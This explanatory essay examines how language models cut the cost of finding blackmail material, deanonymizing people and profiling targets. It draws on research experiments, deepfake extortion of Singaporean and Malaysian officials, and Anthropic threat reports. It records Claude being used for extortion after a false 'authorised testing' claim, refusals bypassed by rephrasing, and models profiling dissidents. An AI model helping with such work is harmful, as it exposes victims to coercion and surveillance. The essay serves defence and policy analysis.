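Carlini and colleagues start from the premise that criminals once had to choose between studying one valuable target, such as a bank, and attacking millions of people in the same crude way, because doing both took too much human labour. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a crude attack. Every victim gets much the same demand, even though some have backups and others have something on their computer that they would pay far more to keep secret.

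The researchers express the value of an attack to a criminal as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and building the attack

Searching for each victim's secrets could raise the profit per victim, but when people had to do the reading, the search cost more than it brought in. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs will make it cheap enough to do for every victim.

### What the models found

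| Material | What the model found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half a million emails, searched for passwords | Over 600, at above 95% precision | $60–100 |
| The same emails, searched for relationships | One affair | Several thousand dollars |
| 680 recordings of calls and meetings | Three that incriminated the company | Up to $15 |
| One million images from the web | 12 with sensitive financial details, among 210 flagged | About $10,000 |

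Older software for detecting leaks of sensitive data found about 300 passwords for $1.50, with a precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) of just under 70 per cent. Its results also depended heavily on language. When the researchers translated 1,000 documents, it found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin versions, while the LLM's results varied by no more than 6 per cent between languages. A foreign intelligence service would once have needed translators for this work.

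The search for relationships most resembles a search for blackmail material. The researchers grouped the emails by employee and, without mentioning affairs, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to describe the people each employee wrote to. The model identified one employee's wife, with whom he discussed groceries and errands, and a colleague with whom he flirted and arranged secret meetings. It correctly concluded from clues scattered across many messages that he was having an affair. No other model the researchers tried could do this reliably.

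In one of the recorded calls, someone asked the staff of a power plant to invent a reason for shutting it down. The recordings averaged two minutes each, or about 23 hours in total, so using the model to listen cost roughly 65 cents an hour. At that price, monitoring one of the telephone lines that Montesinos's agents tapped would cost about $110 a week, even if people talked on it day and night. Having people listen instead would take more than four full-time salaries.

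Models could also read scans and photographs. In 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, one model found 708 genuine Social Security numbers and 59 false ones, while older tools found 142 genuine ones. The researchers had to get around the model's refusals first, and it still refused to transcribe 1,067 pages. A pair of models examined 540 photographs that one researcher had taken on his phone, worked out his relatives' names and birth dates, and found medical information on an invoice.

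### The cost of one mailbox

Suppose the search for relationships cost $3,000, or $20 a mailbox. A person who spent ten seconds on each email would need about 1,390 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $69,500, or about $463 a mailbox, which is 23 times the model's cost. This underestimates the human cost, because the reader would also have to connect a remark about breakfast with a related remark thousands of messages earlier.

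Using a model instead of human readers can make a large difference to a criminal's profits, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a criminal spends $10,000 to gain access to 1,000 people's computers. Sending everyone the same demand brings in an average of $15 a victim, for a profit of $5,000. Threats based on each victim's secrets would bring in $100 a victim. The criminal would lose $373,000 if human readers searched for those secrets at $463 a mailbox, but would make $70,000 if a model did it at $20 a mailbox.

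For someone trying to seize power, though, one judge's ruling may be worth far more than $463. The low cost of searching email would mainly help them choose among many possible targets. At $20 each, searching the mail of all 120 members of Peru's Congress would have cost $2,400, no more than half of what Montesinos typically paid a single legislator each month.

These figures exclude the cost of obtaining the email. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the victim's computer, which is probably harder if the victim is a general. A government or employer that runs the mail server can get the email without breaking in.

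### Prices and abilities in late 2026

In 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet read, so $3,000 would have paid for a billion tokens. The table shows the cost of having newer models read the same amount. It leaves out the cost of the models' answers, which are short by comparison, and does not adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | All 150 mailboxes | One mailbox |
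|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 | $3,000 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $8,000 | $53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2,000 | $13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $150 | $1 |

The prices of the two newer Claude models follow from the discounts on Anthropic's current price list, and the price of V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, comes from DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. Anthropic's strongest public model costs more per token than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but a coercer may not need it. V4.1 Flash is about two years newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and very likely reads email at least as well, though only a repeat of the experiment could confirm that. According to CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, V4.1 Flash can also take in images and up to a million tokens at once, and anyone can download its weights.

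Studies of AI prices give very different rates of decline because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. (Carlini and colleagues cite these figures as the fall over three years, which greatly understates the rate.) Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compared models within the same part of the market and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest class and every 1.55 years in the middle class. These declines are slower, probably because the models in each class were also improving.

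Prices sometimes rise, as in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised the off-peak price of an earlier Flash model from $0.14 to $0.22 per million tokens read, according to APIYI. The September price of $0.15 only brought it back to about its earlier level. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods work mainly by getting models to write longer answers, which makes each task more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability is still falling fast. Ord's point matters less for searching a mailbox, since most of that work is reading rather than writing.

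### Weaknesses of the experiment

The emails are about 25 years old, and Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into how often any particular secret appeared in them. People today probably conduct affairs by phone message more often than by work email. The emails have also been public for so long that Claude may have seen them, or articles about them, during training, which could have made the affair easier to spot.

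A single affair is also very little evidence. Nobody has a complete list of the secrets in those 150 mailboxes, so we can't tell what share of them the model found. Carlini (2025) writes in *Are large language models worth it?*, an essay based on a talk, that there is very likely something "blackmailable for every person", and that recent malware has already begun to look for it. The experiment doesn't establish the first claim, since it turned up one affair among 150 people. It doesn't refute the claim either, because the model was describing relationships, not looking for everything damaging, and a work mailbox covers only part of someone's life.

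False alarms were common in some tests. Of the 210 web images that the model flagged as financially sensitive, 187 were harmless, such as stock photos of credit cards. Carlini and colleagues argue that mistakes matter little to criminals, because if a tenth of their attempts fail, they lose only a tenth of the value. That is reasonable for someone who sends thousands of anonymous demands, but not for someone plotting to take power, because one wrongly accused judge could expose the plan.

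For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't threaten anyone, so the experiment didn't test whether the people in the emails would have given in.

Carlini and colleagues also doubted that the models of early 2025 would help states much, because states already had all the resources they needed for sophisticated attacks. This is convincing for a handful of important targets, since an intelligence service can assign them as many analysts as it likes, but less so for very large collections such as the OPM files. Even a rich state might not pay people to read millions of files that mostly contain nothing useful. The researchers were mainly interested in criminals who want money, and did not test whether the models would help states.

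### Finding the person behind an anonymous account

An official whose work email is dull may write more frankly under a pseudonym, for example about an addiction or a superior. Someone can use that writing as leverage only if they can connect it to the official.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started from the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and looked for their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 candidates. All of them had linked to LinkedIn from their forum accounts, so the researchers knew the right answers. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had LLMs compare what remained. The system could decline to answer when unsure. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found the accounts of 45 per cent of the people, compared with 0.1 per cent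 for an older statistical method.

A second test went in the opposite direction, from an account to a name. An AI agent with web search received descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6, including unsuccessful attempts.

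People who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, so these success rates are probably too high for people who are trying to. Lermen and colleagues think the rate of wrong answers should carry over better to real cases. But most officials presumably have no account on any given forum, and each official without one gives the system another chance to pick the wrong person. The researchers used Reddit accounts to estimate what would happen if only one search in 10,000 had a true match. A system tuned so that nine in ten of its answers were right would still find about 9 per cent of the true matches.

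Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on real interviews in which scientists had discussed their use of AI. Anthropic had published the interviews without names. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had no list of the right answers, so they had to judge the matches themselves.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by generating 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. They tested 15 set-ups of different models, and the best five named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. The models' stated confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. Across the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18 and 45 per cent of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked as high-confidence. Some errors would harm bystanders,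 because when the right name appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose it, it usually named another real person.

Models seem to have quickly become better at identifying people from interviews. On 143 of these interviews, each of which at least one set-up had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42 per cent of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified up to 95 per cent. Part of that gap may be due to size, since Mini was a small model even when it was new.

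Other records can also identify people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Given only two of a person's ratings, slightly altered, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the specialised method from the original attack and 53 per cent for Claude 4.5. They also gave an agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had published in 2006, and confirmed the identities of ten people. They had picked histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so a quarter is not a typical rate. Once a search history is linked to a name, any search in it about debt or illness could be used as leverage.

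Models sometimes identify people without being asked. In another test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to a named person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis. Someone compiling statistics on a supposedly anonymous staff survey could therefore end up with respondents' names.

These methods work poorly on some kinds of text. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best LLMs struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

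### Guessing private traits

A model can also guess facts that a person never stated, which researchers call attribute inference. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who tries to guess as many traits as possible correctly, such as age, location and gender, from what people write. Lermen and colleagues report that AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating AI agents, extracted such traits from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. A full dossier would still often contain a mistake. If each of eight guesses has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, all eight will be right only 43 per cent of the time.

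Most of these traits are hardly secret, and knowing an official's age gives nobody power over them. The traits are more useful for narrowing down who wrote an anonymous post. A guess about someone's sexuality or health could do more damage, but a blackmailer would still need proof. There is also little research on inferring traits indirectly. It made up only 5.8 per cent of the published work surveyed in *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for a broader view of AI and privacy, and much of it concerned older technology.

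### Defences

Removing names from a text does little to protect the people in it. After Wen and Li masked names and similar details in the 143 interviews, at least one of 12 set-ups could still identify the person in 85 per cent of them. A job title combined with a project and a date is often enough to identify someone. Replacing such details with false ones worked better, cutting the set-ups' average success rate from 75 to 34 per cent, but it also falsifies the record.

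AI companies can train their models to refuse these searches, or monitor how customers use the models. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about both, because an attacker can split the work into summaries and comparisons that each look harmless. Wen and Li found that instructing models to protect privacy cut the average success rate to 22 per cent. However, one model that never gave a name under this instruction still retrieved the right name in 62 per cent of the interviews, so a user who could see its searches might learn the answer. Someone running a downloaded model can leave out the instruction, and no company is monitoring what they do. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used models that anyone can download.

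Organisations that hold the data may be able to do more. Carlini and colleagues suggest software that detects when a program is searching a computer for personal information or running an LLM on it. An attacker who can't run a model on the victim's computer has to copy the files elsewhere, which is slower and easier to notice. Lermen and colleagues recommend that websites limit bulk downloads of users' posts. For individuals, *Beyond PII* (2025) describes browser extensions that highlight personal details in a message before the user sends it.

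Keeping less data protects people even if an attacker gets in. Lermen and colleagues found good evidence that the amount of text matters. They matched people's comments in a general film forum on Reddit with their comments in more specialised ones. With the system tuned so that 90 per cent of its answers were right, it matched 3 per cent of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Deleting old email should also help, because the clues to something like the Enron affair are spread over many messages.

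Public bodies cannot delete all of their officials' correspondence, because the law often requires them to keep it and investigators may need it. Prosecutors in Peru relied on the tapes and receipts that Montesinos had kept, and a rule that let officials routinely erase their messages would protect corrupt officials as well as potential blackmail victims. A reasonable compromise would be to delete private messages early and move official ones to an archive that an intruder can't reach from the official's own account.

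## Criminal extortion with AI: stolen data and faked images

The researchers who searched the Enron emails did not threaten anyone, but criminals have since used Claude to search stolen files and have demanded money from the files' owners. Others, instead of searching for secrets, have sent politicians sexual images faked to show the recipient. These criminals seem to have wanted money rather than power, but they faced many of the same problems as a plotter who wants to control a judge or a general.

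### A lone criminal and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into computer networks and copy files. Claude Code is a tool that lets the AI model Claude write and run programs. The criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

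Claude then sorted thousands of personal, financial and medical records, and studied each victim's finances to decide how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, though Anthropic also writes that some exceeded $500,000. Claude drafted a separate ransom note for each victim, with a deadline of two or three days.

It also wrote "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation, selling the data, and extorting individuals whose details were in it. Anthropic's reconstruction of one plan includes the option of threatening an organisation's largest donors with disclosure of their donations, with an estimate of how much to ask from each.

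Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid, whether the criminal contacted any individuals, or how often Claude misjudged what a victim could afford. It is therefore unclear whether the tailored demands earned more than a standard ransom note would have.

Anthropic thinks AI allowed one person to do the work of a criminal team. A plotter would benefit from this even more than a thief, because any accomplice might reveal the plot. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building tools to detect similar activity.

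### Browsing habits and stolen databases

Another person in the same report used Claude to analyse stealer logs, which are files of browser and other data that malware has copied from infected computers. The software sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories such as social media, games and the dark web, ranked them by number of visits, and built a profile of the victim's habits. Its maker showed off the software on a Russian-speaking hacking forum.

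Anthropic mentions no extortion based on these profiles, and visiting a website proves little about a person. But people look up debts and illnesses that they would not mention in a work email, so their browser data may contain more leverage than the Enron mailboxes did.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers much larger thefts. Some of the thieves were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the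 work.

A company that pays such a gang is buying a promise to keep the data private. A well-known gang has some reason to keep that promise, because future victims are more likely to pay if it kept its word to past ones. But Anthropic found that the affiliates used their own tools and methods and stored stolen data for reuse and sale. Each affiliate can profit by breaking a promise, while the others share the damage to the gang's reputation.

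People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In one case, a Russian-speaking group stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million, either as a ransom or by selling the data. Anthropic does not say that the group received any of the money.

The most political case, which involved no ransom, took place in the spring of 2026. A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this with tens of millions of records from other breaches, some from health and justice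 systems, to create dark-web services where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a particular political movement.

The hacktivist showed that one person can now build the kind of combined database that people feared a foreign government would make from the OPM files, although a blackmailer would have kept such a collection private.

### Faked images sent to officials

Singapore's officials have faced at least two waves of extortion with faked images. The first came by post, and the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Mails* (2024) records more than 70 reports between March and April of that year. In April the foreign minister and two other members of parliament said on social media that they had received letters with fake images and threats, according to Bernama's *Singapore Fm, Several Mps Receive Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats* (2024).

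The second wave came by email in late November. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024) gives the fullest account. More than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies reported emails that threatened to publish a compromising video unless they paid 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar. Each email contained a supposed screenshot from the video. The text and images were identical except for the face, which the senders seem to have copied from sites such as LinkedIn.

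The recipients included 12 male political office-holders. Five of them were Cabinet ministers, according to *In Singapore, political office-holders, gov’t agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* (Chiu and Lim, 2024). Staff at public hospitals and members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council received similar emails.

The government told recipients to report the emails and not to pay. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Emails* (2024) warned that paying would encourage the senders to demand more. The ministry also published a list of the office-holders affected. This probably weakened the threat, because anyone who later saw such a video would already have heard that it was fake.

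By 28 November nobody had reported losing money, and the police were still investigating. However, an official who had paid would have had good reason not to report it.

It isn't certain that the senders used AI. The ministry called the images deepfakes, but the police advisory described them only as "manipulated". The police don't count deepfakes of public figures, partly because forensic tests can't always show whether someone used AI, as the minister for home affairs explained in *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures*.

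Singapore was approaching a general election, and some experts suggested that the senders might have wanted to destabilise the country, according to The Express Tribune's *Deepfake extortion plot could've destabilised Singapore’s politics ahead of elections* (2024). But the senders asked only for money, and they also wrote to hospital staff and to politicians in another territory, which looks more like ordinary crime.

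A very similar campaign reached Malaysia in September 2025. A member of parliament received an email threatening to spread a fake lewd video of him unless he paid 100,000 USDT within three days (Bernama's *Four Reports Of AI Video Blackmail Attempts Targeting Elected Officials Received*, 2025). Within days ten politicians had come forward, and a newspaper printed their nearly identical screenshots together. One recipient called the attempt "lazy and unprofessional" (MustShareNews' *10 Malaysian politicians targeted in AI sex video blackmail, scammers demand S$127K*). A deputy minister told reporters he considered it a scam, not a credible threat, and doubted it had anything to do with politics (Newswav's *Govt vows firm action over AI-generated blackmail emails sent to nine lawmakers*).

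Reusing the same images made the threats less believable. A coercer could avoid this by making a different video for each target, which image and video generators have made much cheaper. Reports would be harder to avoid. The earlier arithmetic assumed that 5 per cent of targets would report a threat. The rate in Singapore is unknown because nobody knows how many emails went out, but more than 100 recipients reported them within about two days. A thief abroad can ignore that many reports, but one report to an honest investigator could end a plot to gain power.

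### How much harm a fake does

A coercer who can fake evidence doesn't need to find a real secret, so they can threaten honest people too. The senders in Singapore needed only a photograph. But an honest target has less reason to hide the threat from the police or an employer. The target has more to fear if people would believe the fake, or if it would do harm even if they didn't.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 people and found that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while fake text did not. Crude video editing did as much harm as AI. Sexual images seem to do harm too. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports an experiment with 1,904 Americans in which explicit fakes made people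 less trusting of a fictitious politician and less willing to vote for them. The effect was stronger for men.

Warning viewers that a video is fake reduces its influence but does not eliminate it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting that he had taken a bribe. In one of their experiments, 86 per cent of those who saw it without a warning judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 47 per cent of those who had just read that this particular video was a deepfake. When background noise drowned out the confession, 10 per cent judged him guilty because of the video.

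In an earlier version of the experiment, 28 of the 52 people who read and believed the warning that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. Part of this effect may have arisen because the official didn't exist and participants treated the confession as part of the story they had been asked to judge. The groups were also small, with only 34 people in the one that produced the 47 per cent figure.

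*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes similar results from experiments by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The deepfakes showed well-known politicians making extreme statements that were out of character. Most viewers suspected something was wrong but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them before. Fact checks made viewers even more sceptical of the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Dan, by contrast, found that journalists' fact checks could reduce the harm.

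The damage in Hameleers's experiments had largely faded by the end of the week. An official who expects this might refuse to pay and wait for the scandal to pass. But a candidate facing an election in three days, or a judge about to rule on a disputed result, may not have a week to recover. Real scandals may also last longer, since participants in the experiments saw the video only once or twice and no rival politician kept bringing it up.

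### Denying real material

Fakes can also make genuine material less useful to a blackmailer. If people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented denial in which the politician either claimed that there was too much false information around for anyone to know what was true, or blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each denial raised support for the politician, compared with saying nothing, in the two experiments that used video as well as text. Effects are in standard deviations,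 a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually consider an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Evidence and denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, "nobody can know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, "my opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, "nobody can know what is true" | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, "my opponents are behind this" | No clear effect | 0.14 |

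In the 2021 experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. A denial reduced this to between 32 and 34 per cent. Only one of the four tests with video found a benefit from denial. The second experiment took place just after an election, when people may have been more willing to blame the other party. More of them had also heard of deepfakes by then.

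These experiments are at least four years old, and fakes have improved a great deal since. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that denial does work against video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, and told them the politician had allegedly been drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership a little above 4 out of 7, compared with about 3 among those who read the apology.

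However, Grohmann and colleagues did not include a comparison group that read neither response, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the denial raised them. Their analysis supports this, since only about a sixth of the difference in ratings came from people's greater belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may be because an apology confirms the accusation.

Other evidence suggests that denial can weaken video evidence without destroying it. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the genuine version of the bribery video a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty based on the video fell from 90 to 66 per cent. In another experiment, about a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, the same false label reduced that share only from 83 to 79 per cent. Marquart questioned 788 people twice and found that calling an authentic video misinformation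 made it less credible for at least three days. Participants found the stronger accusation of deliberate deception less believable.

The person's reputation also affects whether people believe a denial. In July 2023 a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, claimed that a leaked recording of him was an AI fake. Investigators showed that it was authentic. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), the public mostly distrusted his denial, and many people cited his bad reputation as a reason.

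A denial can be useful even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, points out that a defendant who calls a genuine video fake can delay a trial and force the court into expensive disputes between experts. An official who thinks they could do the same has less to fear from exposure.

LLMs find secrets most cheaply in text, but the experiments suggest that denial also works best against text. A blackmailer can therefore find a leaked email about an affair cheaply, but the victim can deny it fairly easily unless the blackmailer can prove where it came from. A video recording is harder to deny, but getting one usually requires a hidden camera or a hacked phone.

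These experiments measured the opinions of strangers, but an official may be more afraid of what a spouse or an employer will think. The liar's dividend may be much smaller with those people, because they know where the official was on the night in question and can check the story.

### From one payment to lasting obedience

Several of the criminals' methods would also work for someone seeking power. AI can sort stolen records, estimate how much pressure each target can withstand and draft a different threat for each. But political obedience is much harder to obtain than a ransom, and it is not obvious that AI helps much with the added difficulty.

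An extortionist who wants money can profit even if nearly every attempt fails. If one person in 100 had paid the sum demanded in Singapore, the senders would have made about $50,000 for very little work, and it wouldn't have mattered who paid. But someone who needs three particular judges to comply can't replace the ones who refuse.

A demand for money reveals little about who sent it, but few people would benefit from a judge upholding an emergency decree, so a demand for that immediately suggests a suspect. An extortionist can also see on a public ledger that money has arrived, whereas an official who has promised to help can delay, do the work badly or secretly warn someone.

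The greatest difference is that an extortion victim pays once, while a coerced official may have to obey for months or years. Suppose a coerced official has a 10 per cent chance each month of refusing an order or going to the police (an invented figure). The chance that the official obeys for a full year is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 per cent. If five such officials decide independently, the chance that they all obey for the year is about one in 550. Montesinos dealt with this problem by paying people every month, which gave them a reason to continue.

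Some political demands are closer to a ransom because a single act of compliance is enough. A plotter may need only one vote, or a commander to do nothing for one night. If an insider at a frontier lab copies the model weights and hands them over, the coercer can keep them even if the insider confesses the next day.

A fake could also be the start of a longer hold on someone. In the earlier formula, a target gives in if (q − r)E is greater than C. Suppose a fake video would do an official harm of E = 40, and complying lowers the chance of exposure from q = 0.8 to r = 0.6. Then (q − r)E is 8, so the official would refuse a demand with C = 15 but might agree to one with C = 5, such as passing on an internal memo.

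Passing on the memo gives the coercer a real secret. If exposure of that leak would do the official 100 units of harm, the left side rises to 20, and the official will now give in to the demand that would do them 15 units. Calling the video a fake no longer helps, because the coercer has the memo and perhaps a record of how it arrived. An official who reports the fake before giving up anything has only the video to explain.

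## State files on exploitable people compiled with Claude

A security service can keep a file on someone for years before it wants anything from them. In the September 2026 report that described the ShinyHunters thefts, Anthropic wrote that people working for several governments had used Claude to compile such files. Its investigators could read these users' prompts and Claude's responses, so they saw files that outsiders normally see only after a leak or a change of regime. They usually couldn't see how anyone later used the files.

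The table covers six of the operations, with the codes Anthropic gives them.

| Operation | What Claude refused | Who Anthropic thinks was behind it | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on religious leaders in Asia (GTG-14020) | No refusals reported | An intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government; no confidence level given | None |
| Search for informants in Syria (GTG-14010) | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale | An operator aligned with the Chinese government; low confidence that it was a contractor and not a state body | Offers of payment |
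| Files on Chinese dissidents and petitioners (GTG-14021) | A weekly report on unrest, until the user rephrased the request | Local police and state security; no confidence level given | None |
| Domestic surveillance in Iran (GTG-34007) | Explicit profiling and propaganda, but not much of the surveillance software | Iranian paramilitary security bodies; high confidence | One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year |
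| Files on European politicians and UN experts (GTG-84002) | No refusals reported | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE); high confidence | Social media campaigns; unknown whether the files reached anyone |
| Phone interception in Mali (GTG-50027) | No refusals reported | Probably a consultant working with state intelligence | The platform is in place |

Anthropic does not report that anyone in these cases received a threat, let alone gave in to one. The cases therefore give evidence of how states prepare to pressure people, but little evidence of how often the pressure works.

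### Religious leaders in Asia

The files most like a blackmailer's came from a group of accounts in China. These files covered senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some of the people in them were well known, but others were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. One user told Claude that they worked as an information security officer for the Chinese state.

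Claude wrote the files in Chinese from templates, using sources in several languages. The templates called for the person's activities related to China, any scandals, and their *zhuashou*, literally something to grab hold of. According to Anthropic, the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that courts or pressures groups outside the party, uses this word for exploitable leverage. Chinese officials and managers also use it more loosely, for any practical way to make progress on a task. Since the templates listed scandals separately, the *zhuashou* may have included friendlier ways to approach the person, such as through a mutual acquaintance or a wish to visit China.

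Anthropic writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows the unit's earlier size. If "thousands" means 2,000, the office completes about 95 each working day. One person would have five minutes to check each investigation and ten people would have 50, so the office probably doesn't verify much in either case.

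A template with a field for scandals makes false entries more likely, because an LLM may fill the field with a rumour. But a false rumour is less dangerous to a security service than to a plotter, because the service has little to fear from its own police and can check a file properly when it needs it.

The operators drew on social media, including WeChat, Weibo, LinkedIn and Facebook, where people seldom post secrets that could be used to blackmail them. They also collected birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates and account names. Though not shameful, these details make it easier to find the same person in stolen records, such as the hotel and insurance data that US officials say China already holds. The operators also gathered floor plans of places of worship, which have no obvious use in blackmail and suggest that somebody was considering physical surveillance.

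### Relatives within a state's reach

Another operation aligned with China looked for informants in Syria, where Uyghur fighters had recently joined the new army. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and China regards the fighters' units as terrorists. The operator extracted conversations from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these conversations into profiles that noted signs of money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment with the cause. The operator also picked out people who still had relatives in Xinjiang.

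The operator spoke no Arabic but contacted people who might have access to the units and offered them money for reports on those units. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who criticised the drafts. The operator was trying to do without the kind of trusted go-betweens that Montesinos had needed. But Anthropic doesn't say that anyone accepted an offer, so the case shows only that AI can make such attempts much easier.

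A state can keep using someone's relatives as leverage after carrying out one threat, while a blackmailer can publish a secret only once. An official in Xinjiang, for example, can take away a brother's passport and still threaten the brother's job or freedom.

The earlier formula shows why this matters. A target gives in if (q − r)E is greater than C, where q is now the chance that the relatives suffer after a refusal, and r the chance that they suffer after compliance. Take C = 30 and r = 0.4. Suppose a blackmailer with a secret worth E = 100 publishes after only half of all refusals. The left side is then 10, and the target refuses. A state that starts with a milder punishment, say E = 70, but carries it out nine times in ten raises the left side to 35, and the target gives in. (These numbers are invented.)

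The usual defences against blackmail also fail. The target has nothing to confess and can't dismiss the evidence as fake. A lenient employer can't help the brother. The relatives still live in Xinjiang after the target complies, so the state can make another demand.

The state may not even have to mention the family. In the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, bribes can be smaller when a threat backs them, so a Uyghur offered money by someone who evidently works for China may think of relatives at home and accept less. Some of the people the operator contacted were probably Syrians, since the messages were in Arabic, and only money or conviction would have persuaded them.

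Only someone who controls the place where the relatives live can use this leverage. Anthropic points out that the operator would have needed help from China's domestic security services. A plotter in Washington with no allies in Beijing might learn that an AI researcher's parents live in China but have no way to use that information.

### Files held by the police

Police can act on a file without persuading anyone else. Anthropic linked three sets of accounts to local Chinese security bodies engaged in "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

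In one case, a police academy student asked for a weekly report on threats to stability. Claude refused at first, but after the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people before they could petition the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning, and monitoring their movements and communications. The list may have been a training exercise, since a student requested it, and Anthropic doesn't say whether police acted on it.

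Anthropic believes the second user belonged to a municipal cyber police unit. The user had Claude query a government surveillance database, which held records that only a state has, and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.

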